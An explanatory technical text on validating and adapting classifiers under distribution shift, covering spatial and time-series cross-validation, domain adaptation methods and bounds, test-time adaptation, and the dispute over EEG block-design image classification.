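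One way to define a model's true error is its error on landscapes it was not trained on. *Assessing the Performance of Spatial Cross-Validation Approaches* (Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition. The study simulated 100 landscapes using the same rules, trained a random forest on each, and used it to predict the other 99. The true error averaged 0.715. Random cross-validation within the training landscape estimated it at 0.440, and holding out clusters estimated it at 0.743. Random cross-validation gave an estimate within the middle 90% of the true errors in 2% of runs, compared with 37% for held-out clusters, or about 60% with the best settings. Testing on single points with a buffer also gave estimates that were too low, averaging 0.429. Mahoney and colleagues do not expect these results to apply to the accuracy of a map of the landscape that supplied the training data.

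### Matching test distances to the distances met in use

Most maps fall between an evenly sampled area and an unknown landscape. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, therefore propose choosing the split so that the test is as difficult as the actual task. They measure difficulty by the distance to the nearest training point. The algorithm they use comes from Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, and works as follows:

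1. For every place on the planned map, measure the distance to the nearest training point. These are the distances met in use.
2. For every training point, measure the distance to the nearest other training point. If these distances are not significantly shorter than those met in use, the points are not clustered, and ordinary random cross-validation will do.
3. Otherwise, sort the training points into clusters by location. Try about 100 different numbers of clusters, from a few large ones to many tiny ones.
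4. For each number, merge the clusters into, say, ten folds, which are the groups that take turns as the test set. Put neighbouring clusters in different folds.
5. For each set of folds, measure the distance from every point to the nearest point in another fold. These are the test distances.
6. Keep the folds whose test distances are most like the distances met in use, run the cross-validation, and calculate one score from all the held-out predictions together.

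The algorithm compares distances with the Wasserstein statistic, W. For two lists of equal length, W is the average absolute difference between matching entries after both lists are sorted. Suppose four places on a map lie 5, 10, 30 and 60 km from the nearest training point. If random folds give test distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 km, the differences are 4, 8, 27 and 56 km, so W is 23.75 km. If whole regions give 40, 60, 80 and 100 km, W is 43.75 km. If medium-sized folds give 4, 12, 25 and 50 km, W is 4.5 km, so the algorithm picks them over the other two.

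The 2024 team tested the method on a simulated variable across the Iberian Peninsula, with 100 training points in five different arrangements. The matched folds gave reasonably reliable estimates in all five. Random folds failed when the points were clustered, and held-out regions overestimated the error in nearly every case. W explained 60% to 73% of the variation in how far the estimates were from the truth. In a second simulation, with 5,000 points across Europe, W explained only 28%, and the matched folds underestimated the error for the most strongly clustered arrangement.

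In 2026, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer repeated Wadoux's Amazon simulation and added two harder cases. In one, the training points missed some areas of the map, and in the other they all came from a region outside it. Over 100 repetitions, matched folds gave reliable estimates except in the second case, where every form of cross-validation overstated accuracy, including separated splits that held out regions. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend limiting the map, and any claim about its accuracy, to places whose conditions resemble the training data.

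Brenning and Suesse (2026), in *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction*, allow some mismatch in the test distances and correct the score by weighting the examples. Suppose a test of the forest classifier draws 50% of its examples from under 10 km, 30% from 10 to 50 km and 20% from farther away. The plain average is 83.5%. Each example's weight is its distance band's share of the region divided by that band's share of the test. The weights are 1.4, 0.83 and 0.25, and the weighted average is 89.5%, which is the true accuracy for the region. Brenning and Suesse also weight by environmental conditions. In their simulations, weighting nearly removed the bias, while holding out blocks tended to overstate the error.

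Researchers mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany from 503 monitoring stations, half of which stand in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution is harder to predict in cities, so an unweighted test overstates the error for a mostly rural map. Weighting the stations to correct for this gave error estimates typically 15% to 35% lower than those from other methods, including random cross-validation. A random split can therefore also understate accuracy. However, nobody knows the true error in Germany, and the weighted estimate relied so heavily on a few stations that it contained only as much information as 63 equally weighted ones.

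The 2024 team noted that they had not yet tested distance matching on some problems, including classification. The idea is easy to transfer, since Brenning and Suesse note that distance can also mean the time since the newest training data. If staff retrain a gas classifier every Monday, it never handles data more than a week newer than its training data, and a test on data from six months later would understate its accuracy. If it is used for a year without retraining, the test examples should be spread over the whole year.

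Counting days is less useful when conditions change abruptly. A radio may be easy to recognise for three days and unrecognisable after a restart, so a test should include as many restarts as the radio will go through in use. The builder also has to know the conditions of use in advance. A company that sells a vibration monitor to factories it has never visited doesn't know what distribution its test data should match.

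### Ordinary cross-validation for time series

An autoregressive model predicts the next value of a series from the last few values. In *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series prediction*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed that ordinary cross-validation, which splits the data at random, is valid for such a model if its errors are uncorrelated, meaning that the error at one moment does not help predict the error at another.

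Suppose each day's value is 0.8 times the previous day's value plus fresh noise, and a model learns to predict each day's value from the day before. After a random split, Wednesday's value may be an answer in the test set and also the input for Thursday in the training set. This overlap doesn't inflate a good model's score, because the only part of Wednesday's value that the model can't predict from Tuesday's is Wednesday's noise, and the errors on other days contain no information about it. Training on the neighbouring days gives the model no unfair advantage, so separating them from the test day only wastes data. In experiments, random cross-validation compared favourably with testing on the end of the series.

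Sensor classifiers rarely meet the condition that their errors be uncorrelated. If a classifier mistakes one window of slow walking for standing, it will probably mistake the next one too, because the person and the strap have not changed. A builder could check the errors for correlation, but the check can miss it when the model is flexible. After random cross-validation, Ploton and colleagues found no spatial autocorrelation left in the errors of their biomass model, yet the model could not make useful predictions 100 km from its training data. The argument also assumes that the relationship between past and future values stays the same, so it does not hold under drift.

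### New patients and known patients

The argument between Saeb and colleagues and Max Little over subject-wise splits for medical sensors also depends on the target population. In Little and colleagues, Little summarizes their case as starting from the claim that a classifier will always be used on new people. Their other claims concern the error on new people, so their case depends on the first.

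A subject-wise split can understate the accuracy of a medical device that is used mostly by people in its training data. Suppose a wristband that detects tremor is right for 95% of later windows from those people and for 75% of windows from new people. If known people account for 80% of its use, its accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75 = 91%. A subject-wise split gives 75%, which is 16 points too low. Little's defence of random splits applies only to the 80% of use that comes from known people.

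Training on fewer people in each round may also lower a subject-wise score, as Little suspected. Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, describe the same bias in all cross-validation on small datasets, but still advise holding out whole sessions or people when testing classifiers of brain recordings. Neither kind of split has the statistical guarantees of a probability sample, because volunteers at one clinic are not a random sample of future patients.

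For diagnosis, though, Saeb and colleagues have the better case. A person can be in the training data only if they already have a diagnosis, so the classifier is of little use for that person unless the diagnosis changes. If a healthy participant later develops Parkinson's disease, a classifier that recognises the person will keep labelling them "healthy". A random split can't reveal this failure when every participant keeps the same label throughout the study.

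## The view that classifiers should adapt to new data

In the version of the two-gas experiment in which gas B really raises the reading, the old threshold scores 50% on days 21 to 25 and a new threshold at 2.8 scores 99.97%. The sensor still distinguishes the gases, and only the classifier is out of date. Domain adaptation researchers consider this normal for a sensor in use. A stricter split or a better order of recording would reveal the drop in accuracy in advance but wouldn't prevent it, so they build classifiers that adjust to new data.

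The traditional remedy is recalibration, which means exposing the sensor to known gases and refitting the classifier. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation*, this interrupts monitoring and is often impractical in the field. Unlabelled readings take little extra effort to obtain, because the device collects them anyway. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, give the example of dirt on an inspection camera. The dirt affects a long run of images, so a classifier can use many of them to adjust. They argue that tests that present each damaged image in isolation underestimate the accuracy a classifier could reach in many uses.

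Adapting a classifier to new, unlabelled data is impossible without an assumption about what has not changed, as Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) note in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. Methods differ mainly in which assumption they make, and a method that suits a change in the surroundings can make the classifier worse when the sensor itself has changed.

### Weighting the training examples

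Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, in which only the frequencies of the readings change. The builder gives each training example the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

which is how many times as common the reading x is in the target data as in the source data. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) traces the method to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000 and describes it as widely adopted.

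Suppose 80% of a vibration monitor's training windows come from lightly loaded pumps and 20% from heavily loaded ones, but the proportions are reversed in the plant where it will work. Each window's weight is its load type's share in the plant divided by its share in the training data, which gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for light loads and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for heavy loads. A classifier that mislabels 5% of the light-load windows and 20% of the heavy-load windows has an error of 8% on the training data and 17% in the plant. The weighted training error, 0.8 × 0.25 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 × 20, is also 17%. Brenning and Suesse used the same arithmetic to correct test scores for maps. In domain adaptation, the builder also trains with the weights, so a mistake on a heavy-load window counts 16 times as much as one on a light-load window.

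The weights matter most when no single rule the classifier can learn suits both loads. In Moreno-Torres and colleagues' example of covariate shift, the best dividing line was at zero both before and after the shift, so weighting would hardly move it.

Builders rarely know the two densities, but they can estimate the ratio by training a second classifier to distinguish target windows from source windows. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a window a 0.8 probability of being a target window, that window's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. *Stratified Learning* (2021) lists several methods that estimate the ratio directly. It also warns that weighting can reduce bias but greatly increase variance, especially when each example has many features.

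The variance increases because a few examples carry most of the weight. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) explains that the weighted average then behaves as if it came from far fewer examples. A common estimate of this effective number is (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights), which for 1,000 pump windows is 1,000²/3,250, or about 308. Capping the weights at 2 raises it to about 424, but the heavy-load windows then supply 67% of the total weight instead of 80%, which biases the average towards light loads.

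If a target reading never occurs in the source data, its weight is infinite and there is no training example to apply it to. The drifting gas sensor has this problem because its training data contain no readings near 2.3. Weighting therefore suits changes in how often familiar conditions occur, such as a different mix of loads or temperatures.

### Correcting for a change in class shares

Label shift changes only the proportions of the classes. A fixed classifier still makes the same mistakes in each class at the same rates, so the builder can use those rates to work out the new proportions from the classifier's predictions.

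Suppose that the classifier recognises 90% of the windows in class 1 and wrongly assigns 20% of the windows in class 2 to class 1. In the target data, it assigns 62% of the windows to class 1. If q is the true share of class 1, then

0.9 × q + 0.2 × (1 − q) = 0.62

so 0.7 × q = 0.42 and q = 60%. With more classes, there is one such equation for each label, and the builder solves them together. Lipton and colleagues write them as μ = C · w. The vector μ holds the shares of each predicted label in the target data. C is the confusion matrix, which gives the share of source examples with each combination of predicted and true label, and w holds the ratios of the new class shares to the old ones.

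If the training data were half class 1 and half class 2, the ratios are 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The builder can retrain the classifier with these weights or adjust its probabilities directly. If the classifier gives a window a 45% probability of class 1, the weighted values are 0.45 × 1.2 = 0.54 for class 1 and 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44 for class 2. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives class 1 a probability of 55%, so the label changes from class 2 to class 1.

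Lipton and colleagues require every class in the target data to occur in the training data and the equations to have a unique solution. A classifier that assigns labels at the same rates whatever the true class gives no information about the class shares. Weak classifiers magnify sampling error. With 1,000 independent target windows, the standard error of the 62% is 1.5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.7 raises it to 2.2 points for q. If the recall were 55% and the false positive rate 45%, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error of q about 15 points.

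*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this approach with a maximum-likelihood method from Saerens and colleagues. That method starts with the old class shares, adjusts every predicted probability for them, averages the results to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. It treats the classifier's probabilities as the true ones, so they need to be accurate.

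Both methods give wrong results when the sensor itself drifts. If the false positive rate has risen unnoticed from 20% to 40% and the true share of class 1 is 30%, the classifier assigns 55% of the windows to class 1, and the equation gives a share of 50%. The drifting gas sensor is a worse case because the classifier assigns every reading to B. The method would indicate that only gas B was present, and nothing in the calculation would look wrong.

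### Aligning the features

Feature alignment transforms the readings so that source and target data have similar distributions, then applies one classifier to both. For the gas sensor, subtracting each period's average from its readings may be enough. The training readings average 0.8 and those from days 21 to 25 average 2.8. Subtracting these averages centres gas A on −0.5 and gas B on 0.5 in both periods, and a threshold of zero then scores 99.97% without any new labels.

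This works only if the gases flow equally often in both periods. If 80% of the later trials use gas B, the later average is 3.1, and the threshold of zero is too high for gas B. Accuracy falls to about 89%. If only gas B flows, its readings centre on zero, and the classifier assigns half of them to A. Accuracy would have been 100% with the readings left alone, because the old threshold assigned everything to B.

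A sensor array can also change in how its sensors vary together. For example, two sensors may rise and fall in step until sulphur poisons one of them. Adjusting each sensor's average and spread does not restore that relationship. Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, match the covariance matrices, which hold the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair:

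1. Standardise the features, compute the covariance matrices C_S of the source data and C_T of the target data, and add 1 to every diagonal entry to keep the calculation stable.
2. Transform the source features X_S into X_S · C_S^(−1/2) · C_T^(1/2). The first factor removes the source correlations, and the second introduces those of the target data.
3. Train a classifier on the transformed source features with their labels, and apply it to the target features.

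With one feature, and leaving out the 1 added to each variance, if the source variance is 4 and the target variance is 9, the builder multiplies the source values by 3/2. Sun and colleagues call this method CORAL and implement all of it in four lines of code.

Distributions with equal covariances can still differ in shape. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) train a network to make source and target features as hard to distinguish as possible, whatever form the difference takes. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, a label predictor learns the labels from the source data, and a domain classifier learns to distinguish source from target inputs. Training adjusts the label predictor and the domain classifier to reduce their own errors. It adjusts the extractor to reduce the label predictor's errors but increase the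 domain classifier's, because a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the domain classifier flips the sign of the gradient passed back to the extractor. If training succeeds, the features still predict the labels but no longer indicate whether an input came from the source or the target.

### A bound on the target error

Ganin and colleagues based their method on a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For two classes and a set H of possible classifiers, such as all single thresholds, every classifier h in the set satisfies

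ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d + λ

Here ε_T(h) and ε_S(h) are h's error rates on the target and source data. The term ½ d is the largest difference between how often any two classifiers in H disagree on source data and how often the same two disagree on target data. The term λ is the sum of source and target errors for the best joint classifier h*, the member of H for which that sum is smallest. Estimates from finite samples add another term, which shrinks as the samples grow.

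The bound is the sum of three inequalities. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the share of target inputs on which h and h* disagree. That share exceeds the share of source inputs on which they disagree by at most ½ d. On the source data, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on a share of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). If ε_S(h) is 2%, ½ d is 10% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 15%.

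The builder can measure the source error from the source labels and estimate the divergence d from unlabelled inputs. Ganin and colleagues use a related estimate, the proxy distance 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error of a classifier trained to distinguish source from target inputs. It is 0 when that classifier can only guess, 1.6 when its error is 10%, and 2 when it makes no mistakes. Alignment is meant to reduce the divergence while keeping the source error low.

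Nobody can compute λ without target labels, because it includes the target error of h*. Practitioners usually assume it is small, but alignment can make it large. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with a single feature. The source readings spread evenly from −1 to 0, with label A up to −0.5 and label B above that. The target readings spread evenly from 1 to 2, with label B below 1.5 and label A from 1.5 up. A rule that assigns B between −0.5 and 1.5 and A elsewhere makes no mistakes on either set, so λ is zero before alignment.

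Suppose that the alignment adds 1 to every source reading and subtracts 1 from every target reading. Both sets are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the divergence is zero. But readings labelled B are above 0.5 in the source data and below 0.5 in the target data, so a classifier that is perfect on the source data gets every target reading wrong. For any classifier, the source and target errors now add up to 100%, so λ has risen from 0 to 1.

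Two Bluetooth chips whose frequency offsets swap as they warm up are a similar case, except that the overall distribution of offsets would stay the same, leaving nothing to align. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (2023) calls such features "label-flipping" and notes that aligning distributions cannot control them.

Alignment also fails when the class shares differ, even if no classes swap. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) points out that identical feature distributions force a classifier to predict each label at the same rate in both sets. If half of the source windows are "walking" and the classifier labels every source window correctly, it also labels half of the target windows "walking". If the true share there is 90%, it gets at least 40% of the target windows wrong. Zhao and colleagues proved a general lower bound of this kind. *Domain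 Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that only align features and reduce source error are fundamentally flawed when class shares differ.

### Why unlabelled data cannot guarantee success

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) examined which assumptions guarantee success when an algorithm has labelled source data and unlabelled target data. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough, as the bound implies. Covariate shift with only one of these is not enough, whatever the algorithm.

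In one construction, all source readings lie on odd multiples of a tiny step and have label 0. All target readings lie on even multiples. No threshold can separate odd from even multiples, so the divergence is tiny. The target readings could all have label 0 or all have label 1. Covariate shift holds either way, because no reading occurs in both sets, so none can have conflicting labels. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases. If it gets a share e of the target readings wrong in one case, it gets 1 − e wrong in the other, so its error is at least 50% in one of them.

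The construction is less artificial than it looks, because readings with many digits also rarely repeat exactly. Assuming that a reading keeps its label helps little in classifying data from a new sensor unless similar readings also have similar labels.

Another pair of examples concerns importance weighting. The source readings spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label A between 0.7 and 0.9 and label B elsewhere. All target readings lie between 0.9 and 1. The classifier assigns B below a single threshold and A above it. The best threshold on the source data is 0.7, which mislabels only the top 10% of source readings but assigns A to every target reading. Importance weighting counts only the source readings above 0.9, which all have label B, so it moves the threshold to 1 and assigns B to every target reading. The unlabelled readings are the same whether or not the labels have changed, but the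 move raises accuracy from 0% to 100% if they have not, and lowers it from 100% to 0% if the target readings now have label A.

These are worst cases, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that domain adaptation works in practice. Real drift has physical causes, and knowing them can justify an assumption. For instance, an engineer may know that ageing moves the baseline but does not change the order of the gases. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion and compares domain adaptation to causal inference, which also often depends on assumptions about things nobody can observe.

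### Adapting during use

Alignment normally needs both the source and target data. A company may not want to put its training recordings on every device, and a small device may be unable to process them. Test-time adaptation uses only the trained classifier and the unlabelled readings it receives.

The simplest version changes the network's normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts a stored mean from each feature and divides the result by a stored standard deviation, both computed on the training data. Schneider and colleagues replace the stored mean with a mixture:

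new mean = N/(N + n) × source mean + n/(N + n) × target mean

The method takes a weighted average of the source and target means, giving the source mean a weight of N and the target mean a weight of n, the number of target examples. With a source mean of 0.8, a target mean of 2.8, N = 8 and n = 24, the new mean is 2.3. The method combines the variances in the same way. A large N limits the effect of an unusual batch but slows the adjustment. The method assumes that the shift appears mainly as changed means and variances inside the network.

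Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjust the scale and shift that each layer applies after normalising. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. The adjustment reduces the entropy of the predictions, H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c), summed over the classes c. With two classes and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1 for a 50:50 prediction, 0.47 for 90:10 and 0.08 for 99:1. Each step uses a batch of inputs:

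1. Compute new normalisation statistics from the batch.
2. Predict the labels of the batch.
3. Change the scales and shifts slightly in the direction that lowers the average entropy.
4. Use the changed network on the next batch.

With a single input, the network could reduce the entropy by assigning a probability of 100% to the class it already rates most likely. Sharing the parameters across a batch prevents this trivial solution.

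The method relies on confident predictions being right more often than less confident ones. That was generally true for the damaged images that Wang and colleagues used, but on a harder shift, from handwritten digits to house numbers, the method raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. With the drifting gas sensor, confident predictions can be wrong because the readings on days 21 to 25 lie so far above the old threshold that a classifier would be almost certain of gas B every time. The entropy of its predictions is already close to zero, so reducing it changes nothing unless new normalisation statistics first move the readings back.

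A related method, pseudo-labelling, trains the classifier on its own predictions as if they were true labels. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) warns that errors can accumulate under entropy minimisation. Pseudo-labelling carries the same risk, since training on a wrong label makes further wrong labels more likely.

Sensor streams can also break the assumption that each batch contains a mix of classes. Wang and colleagues shuffled their test images, so this was usually true for them, but a wristband may record nothing but sleep for hours. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, show that most earlier methods fail badly on such streams, for two reasons. First, subtracting the batch mean removes the features that distinguish sleep from other activities, as happened when only gas B flowed. Second, the unbalanced batch pushes the network towards whatever class is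 currently common.

Their remedy has two parts. First, the network keeps its stored mean for each feature unless the mean within a single window differs from it by more than four standard errors, and then it corrects only for the excess. Second, a memory of 64 examples replaces the batch. When the memory is full, a new example with a less common predicted label replaces one with the most common label, so hours of sleep data cannot fill it. Because the memory is balanced by predicted labels, wrong predictions can leave it unbalanced.

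### Calibrating with a few labelled examples

A few labelled target examples can reveal errors that unlabelled data cannot. If an alignment has swapped two classes, an otherwise nearly perfect classifier will get almost all of ten labelled examples wrong.

The labelled examples can also help to train the classifier. Suppose there are 1,000 source examples and ten target examples. If the builder simply pools them, a classifier that gets all ten target examples wrong adds only one percentage point to its training error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum:

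α × target error + (1 − α) × source error

With α = 0.5, each target example counts as much as 100 source examples. The weighted sum differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d + λ), apart from sampling error. With ½ d + λ = 13%, as in the earlier example, the difference is at most 6.5 points. The best α depends on the divergence and on the number of examples from each set. When the target data are plentiful or very different from the source data, α should be close to 1. When there are only a few target examples, a smaller α reduces the effect of chance variation in them.

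Calibration doesn't stop drift, so it has to be repeated. Trials of both gases on day 21 would give readings around 2.1 and 3.1, which would put the threshold at 2.6. That threshold scores 98.2% over days 21 to 25, but on the last day it misclassifies 16% of gas A readings as gas B.

Some labels are also hard to get on demand. A wristband's owner can walk for a minute when prompted, and a technician can release a reference gas, but nobody will damage a bearing to calibrate a vibration monitor. In a new factory, the classifier's builder may get labelled examples only from healthy machines. These show how normal readings have shifted, but the builder has to assume that readings from damaged machines have shifted with them.

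### Training on many devices and people

The other way to handle a new device is to train on so many devices that the new one falls within the range already seen. Suppose gas sensors of one model have steady baselines that vary between units with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that gas B raises the reading by 1.0 while gas A leaves it unchanged. The noise is 0.1, as before. A threshold learned from a single unit is almost perfect on that unit but scores about 76% on average on other units. A threshold learned from hundreds of units scores about 84%, because the extra units place it in the middle of the range of readings. No fixed threshold on the raw reading can do better.

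If the classifier also receives the reading from just before the gas arrived, it can use the difference between the two readings. The difference has a noise of 0.14, so a threshold of 0.5 classifies about 99.98% of cases correctly on any unit. Training on one unit does not favor the difference, because the raw reading works just as well there. With many units in the training data, the raw reading is less accurate, so the classifier learns to rely on the difference.

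The benefit of varied data therefore depends on whether the input contains stable features. In AlHazbi and colleagues' radio experiments, training on data from more restarts helped only after they had converted the signals into images. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* describes methods that search for stable features directly, by comparing several labelled source datasets and favouring features whose distribution within each class is the same in all of them. Finding these features requires no target data, and they can also be used to check whether an alignment is likely to have swapped the classes.

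There is also some evidence that varied training reduces the need for adaptation. Schneider and colleagues found that new normalisation statistics helped networks trained on 1.2 million images, but the benefit vanished for networks first trained on 3.5 billion images. Few sensor datasets approach that scale, and recording many new devices today gives little information about how they will behave after three years of use. Recording the same devices repeatedly as they age would provide that information, but it would take the full three years.

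### Which shift each method assumes

| Method | Data from the new setting | Shift it can handle | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | Unlabelled readings | Covariate shift | Every target reading could also occur in the training data |
| Confusion-matrix correction | Predictions on unlabelled readings | Label shift | The error rates for each class have not changed |
| Feature alignment | Unlabelled readings | Drift that moves all classes in a similar way | Class shares are similar, and the classes do not swap |
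| New normalisation statistics | Unlabelled readings | Changes in the mean and variance of features | Each batch contains a typical mix of classes |
| Entropy minimisation | Unlabelled readings | Mild shifts | Confident predictions are mostly right |
| Calibration | A few labelled readings | Any, including concept shift | The labelled readings are typical of later use |
| Varied training | None | Differences between devices or people like those in training | Some feature is stable across them |

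Choosing the wrong row can make matters worse. The bearing monitor with 5% errors in each class raises an alarm for about 6% of bearings when one in a hundred is damaged. Suppose one month it raises an alarm for 20%. If the builder assumes label shift, the estimated share of damaged bearings is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05), or about 17%, which is a serious problem for the plant. If the builder assumes that the sensors have worked loose and aligns the features, the alarm rate returns to about 6%, and if the damage is real, most of it goes unreported. *A Comprehensive Review of Algorithms for Drift Compensation* describes a similar risk in gas sensing, where too strong a correction removes the differences between gases along with the drift.

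The alarms alone aren't enough to tell which assumption is right, but a mechanic can find out by opening the pumps that have them. If 17% of the bearings are damaged, about four in five of those with an alarm will be damaged. If the share is still 1%, at most one in twenty will be.

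## Whether brain-signal classifiers recognise images or recording time

Checking a brain-signal classifier is harder than opening a pump, and since 2018 two groups have disagreed about what classifiers learn from one well-known set of recordings. One group thinks they recognise the pictures that volunteers were looking at, while the other thinks they recognise when each recording was made. The recordings are EEG (electroencephalography), which uses electrodes on the scalp to measure small voltages. These voltages come from the brain, muscles, skin and the electrodes themselves, and they drift over time.

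### The 2017 recordings

Spampinato and colleagues published the recordings in 2017 with the paper *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*. Six people looked at 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The photographs came from 40 classes, such as pandas, golf balls and pizzas, with 50 in each class, and each was shown for half a second. A recurrent neural network classified the photographs from 0.44 seconds of EEG each, with 82.9% accuracy. Random guessing would score 2.5%, and the best earlier result the paper cited was 29% with 12 classes.

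A volunteer saw all 50 pandas in one 25-second block, then a blank screen for ten seconds, then all 50 photographs of the next class. Spampinato's group used 80% of the photographs for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. A typical block therefore supplied about 40 training examples and five test examples, often recorded half a second apart. Each person saw only one block per class, so the recording time was enough to identify the label, as in the wind-tunnel gas recordings. A network could score well by learning what the signal was like during each block, whatever was on the screen.

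### Four tests of the block explanation

In *Training on the test set?*, Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) argued that the network had recognised recording time rather than images. They ran the published code on the published recordings and got 93.7%, more than the original paper had reported. When they cut the window to a single millisecond, taken at random while the photograph was on the screen, the network still scored 92.9%. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so one value per electrode at a random moment should reveal little about the picture, though it can reveal a lot about slow drift.

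The longer journal version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, contains four further tests. In the first, Li and colleagues held out whole blocks. Each person saw only one block per class, so a new block of pandas had to come from a new person. They therefore trained on five people and tested on the sixth. Accuracy fell to chance, but that result alone would also be consistent with a real response to the images that differs from person to person.

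To test whether classifiers recognise images or recording time, researchers recorded six new volunteers viewing the same photographs as in an earlier study. One volunteer sat through the whole series of blocks three times, twice with the classes in the same order and once in a different order. Classifiers trained on one run and tested on the other run in the same order did much worse than within a run, but still beat chance if the slow parts of the signal were left in. When the order differed, they scored at chance. A brain response to pandas, for example, should still be recognisable when the order changes. A drift that takes a similar course in every session would no longer help to identify them, because the pandas would come at a different point in it.

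In the second test, subjects saw the photographs in random order, and every classifier scored at chance. In the third, Li and colleagues kept these recordings but gave the first 50 photographs one label, the next 50 another, and so on, regardless of what was in the pictures. Accuracy on the unfiltered recordings became nearly perfect. With the slow parts of the signal filtered out, a convolutional network averaged 53.3% on these meaningless labels and 53.4% on the true classes in the block recordings.

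The fourth test reused the 2017 data. Spampinato's paper had described a filter that keeps only frequencies from 14 to 71 Hz, but the group told Li and colleagues by email that this was a misprint and they hadn't applied it. When Li and colleagues removed everything below 14 Hz and reran the original code, accuracy fell from about 93% to 32.4%. Cut-offs of 10 and 5 Hz gave just under 30%. Most of the original accuracy evidently came from slow changes in the signal. But 32.4% is still 13 times the chance level, and much of the later argument is about where the remaining accuracy comes from.

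Li and colleagues tested a second claim from 2017, that features learned from EEG could help a computer classify photographs. They replaced the EEG features with random numbers built around one random code per class, and the image classifier did as well or better.

### The reply

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) accepted that drift had inflated the 82.9% but denied that it explained the whole score. They filtered the 2017 recordings into frequency bands and tested four networks on each band with the original split. The best result was 48.8%, from their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, using only 55 to 95 Hz. The other three networks scored between 21.8% and 31.9% in that band. A signal at 55 Hz or more completes a cycle in under 20 milliseconds, so the researchers thought slow drift was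 unlikely to have contaminated it.

Their most direct evidence comes from the blank screens shown between sets of pictures. They reasoned that a network that had learned the state of the recording instead of the pictures should label the ten-second blank between pandas and pizzas, for example, as one or the other. Either label counted as correct, so chance was two in 40, or 5%. The four networks scored between 3.8% and 9.1%.

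That result is hard to reconcile with a strong, steady drift in the filtered data, but a weaker drift is still possible. The networks had trained only on recordings of people looking at photographs, and brain activity may differ when the screen goes black, which would cause errors even in a network that relied on drift. Distance in time also matters, because a test photograph usually comes right before or after a training photograph, whereas the middle of a blank period is five seconds from the nearest one.

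Palazzo and colleagues blamed Li's recordings for the large effect of drift. The 2017 volunteers saw ten classes at a time and rested between sessions, which Palazzo and colleagues put at about 4 minutes each. Li's volunteers watched for more than 23 minutes with no reported breaks. Palazzo and colleagues argued that bored people stop attending to pictures, so Li's recordings contain little besides drift. The 4 minutes count only the photographs, while the 23 minutes include blanks. With blanks, a 2017 session lasted 350 seconds, or nearly 6 minutes.

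To support the argument, the reply lists how far above chance the convolutional network scored on data that should contain no information about the labels. The excess was 4.4 points for the 4-minute sessions, 17.1 for a new 11-minute recording, and 50.3 and 61.9 for Li's sessions of 23 and 28 minutes. The excess rises with length, but the two shorter recordings come from one laboratory and the two longer ones from the other. The 4-minute figure also comes from a test with blank screens, and the other three from tests with block labels. The cause may be length or any other difference between the laboratories or the tests.

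The reply also objects that Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each person, whereas the 2017 study pooled all six. Drift differs between people, so pooling should push a network towards features they share. Palazzo and colleagues compared both methods on their own recordings, filtered to between 14 and 70 Hz:

| Network | Training | True classes, photographs in blocks | Meaningless block labels, random order |
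|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network from Li and colleagues | One person at a time | 33.5% | 19.6% |
| Convolutional network from Li and colleagues | Pooled | 26.9% | 15.5% |
| EEG-ChannelNet | One person at a time | 22.0% | 8.9% |
| EEG-ChannelNet | Pooled | 40.5% | 15.8% |

The gap between the last two columns supports Palazzo and colleagues, since Li's recordings showed no gap. But if drift played no part, the last column should be at chance, which they put at 2.5%, and it is three to eight times that. The random-order recordings also had half as many photographs per person, which may have lowered the scores in the last column.

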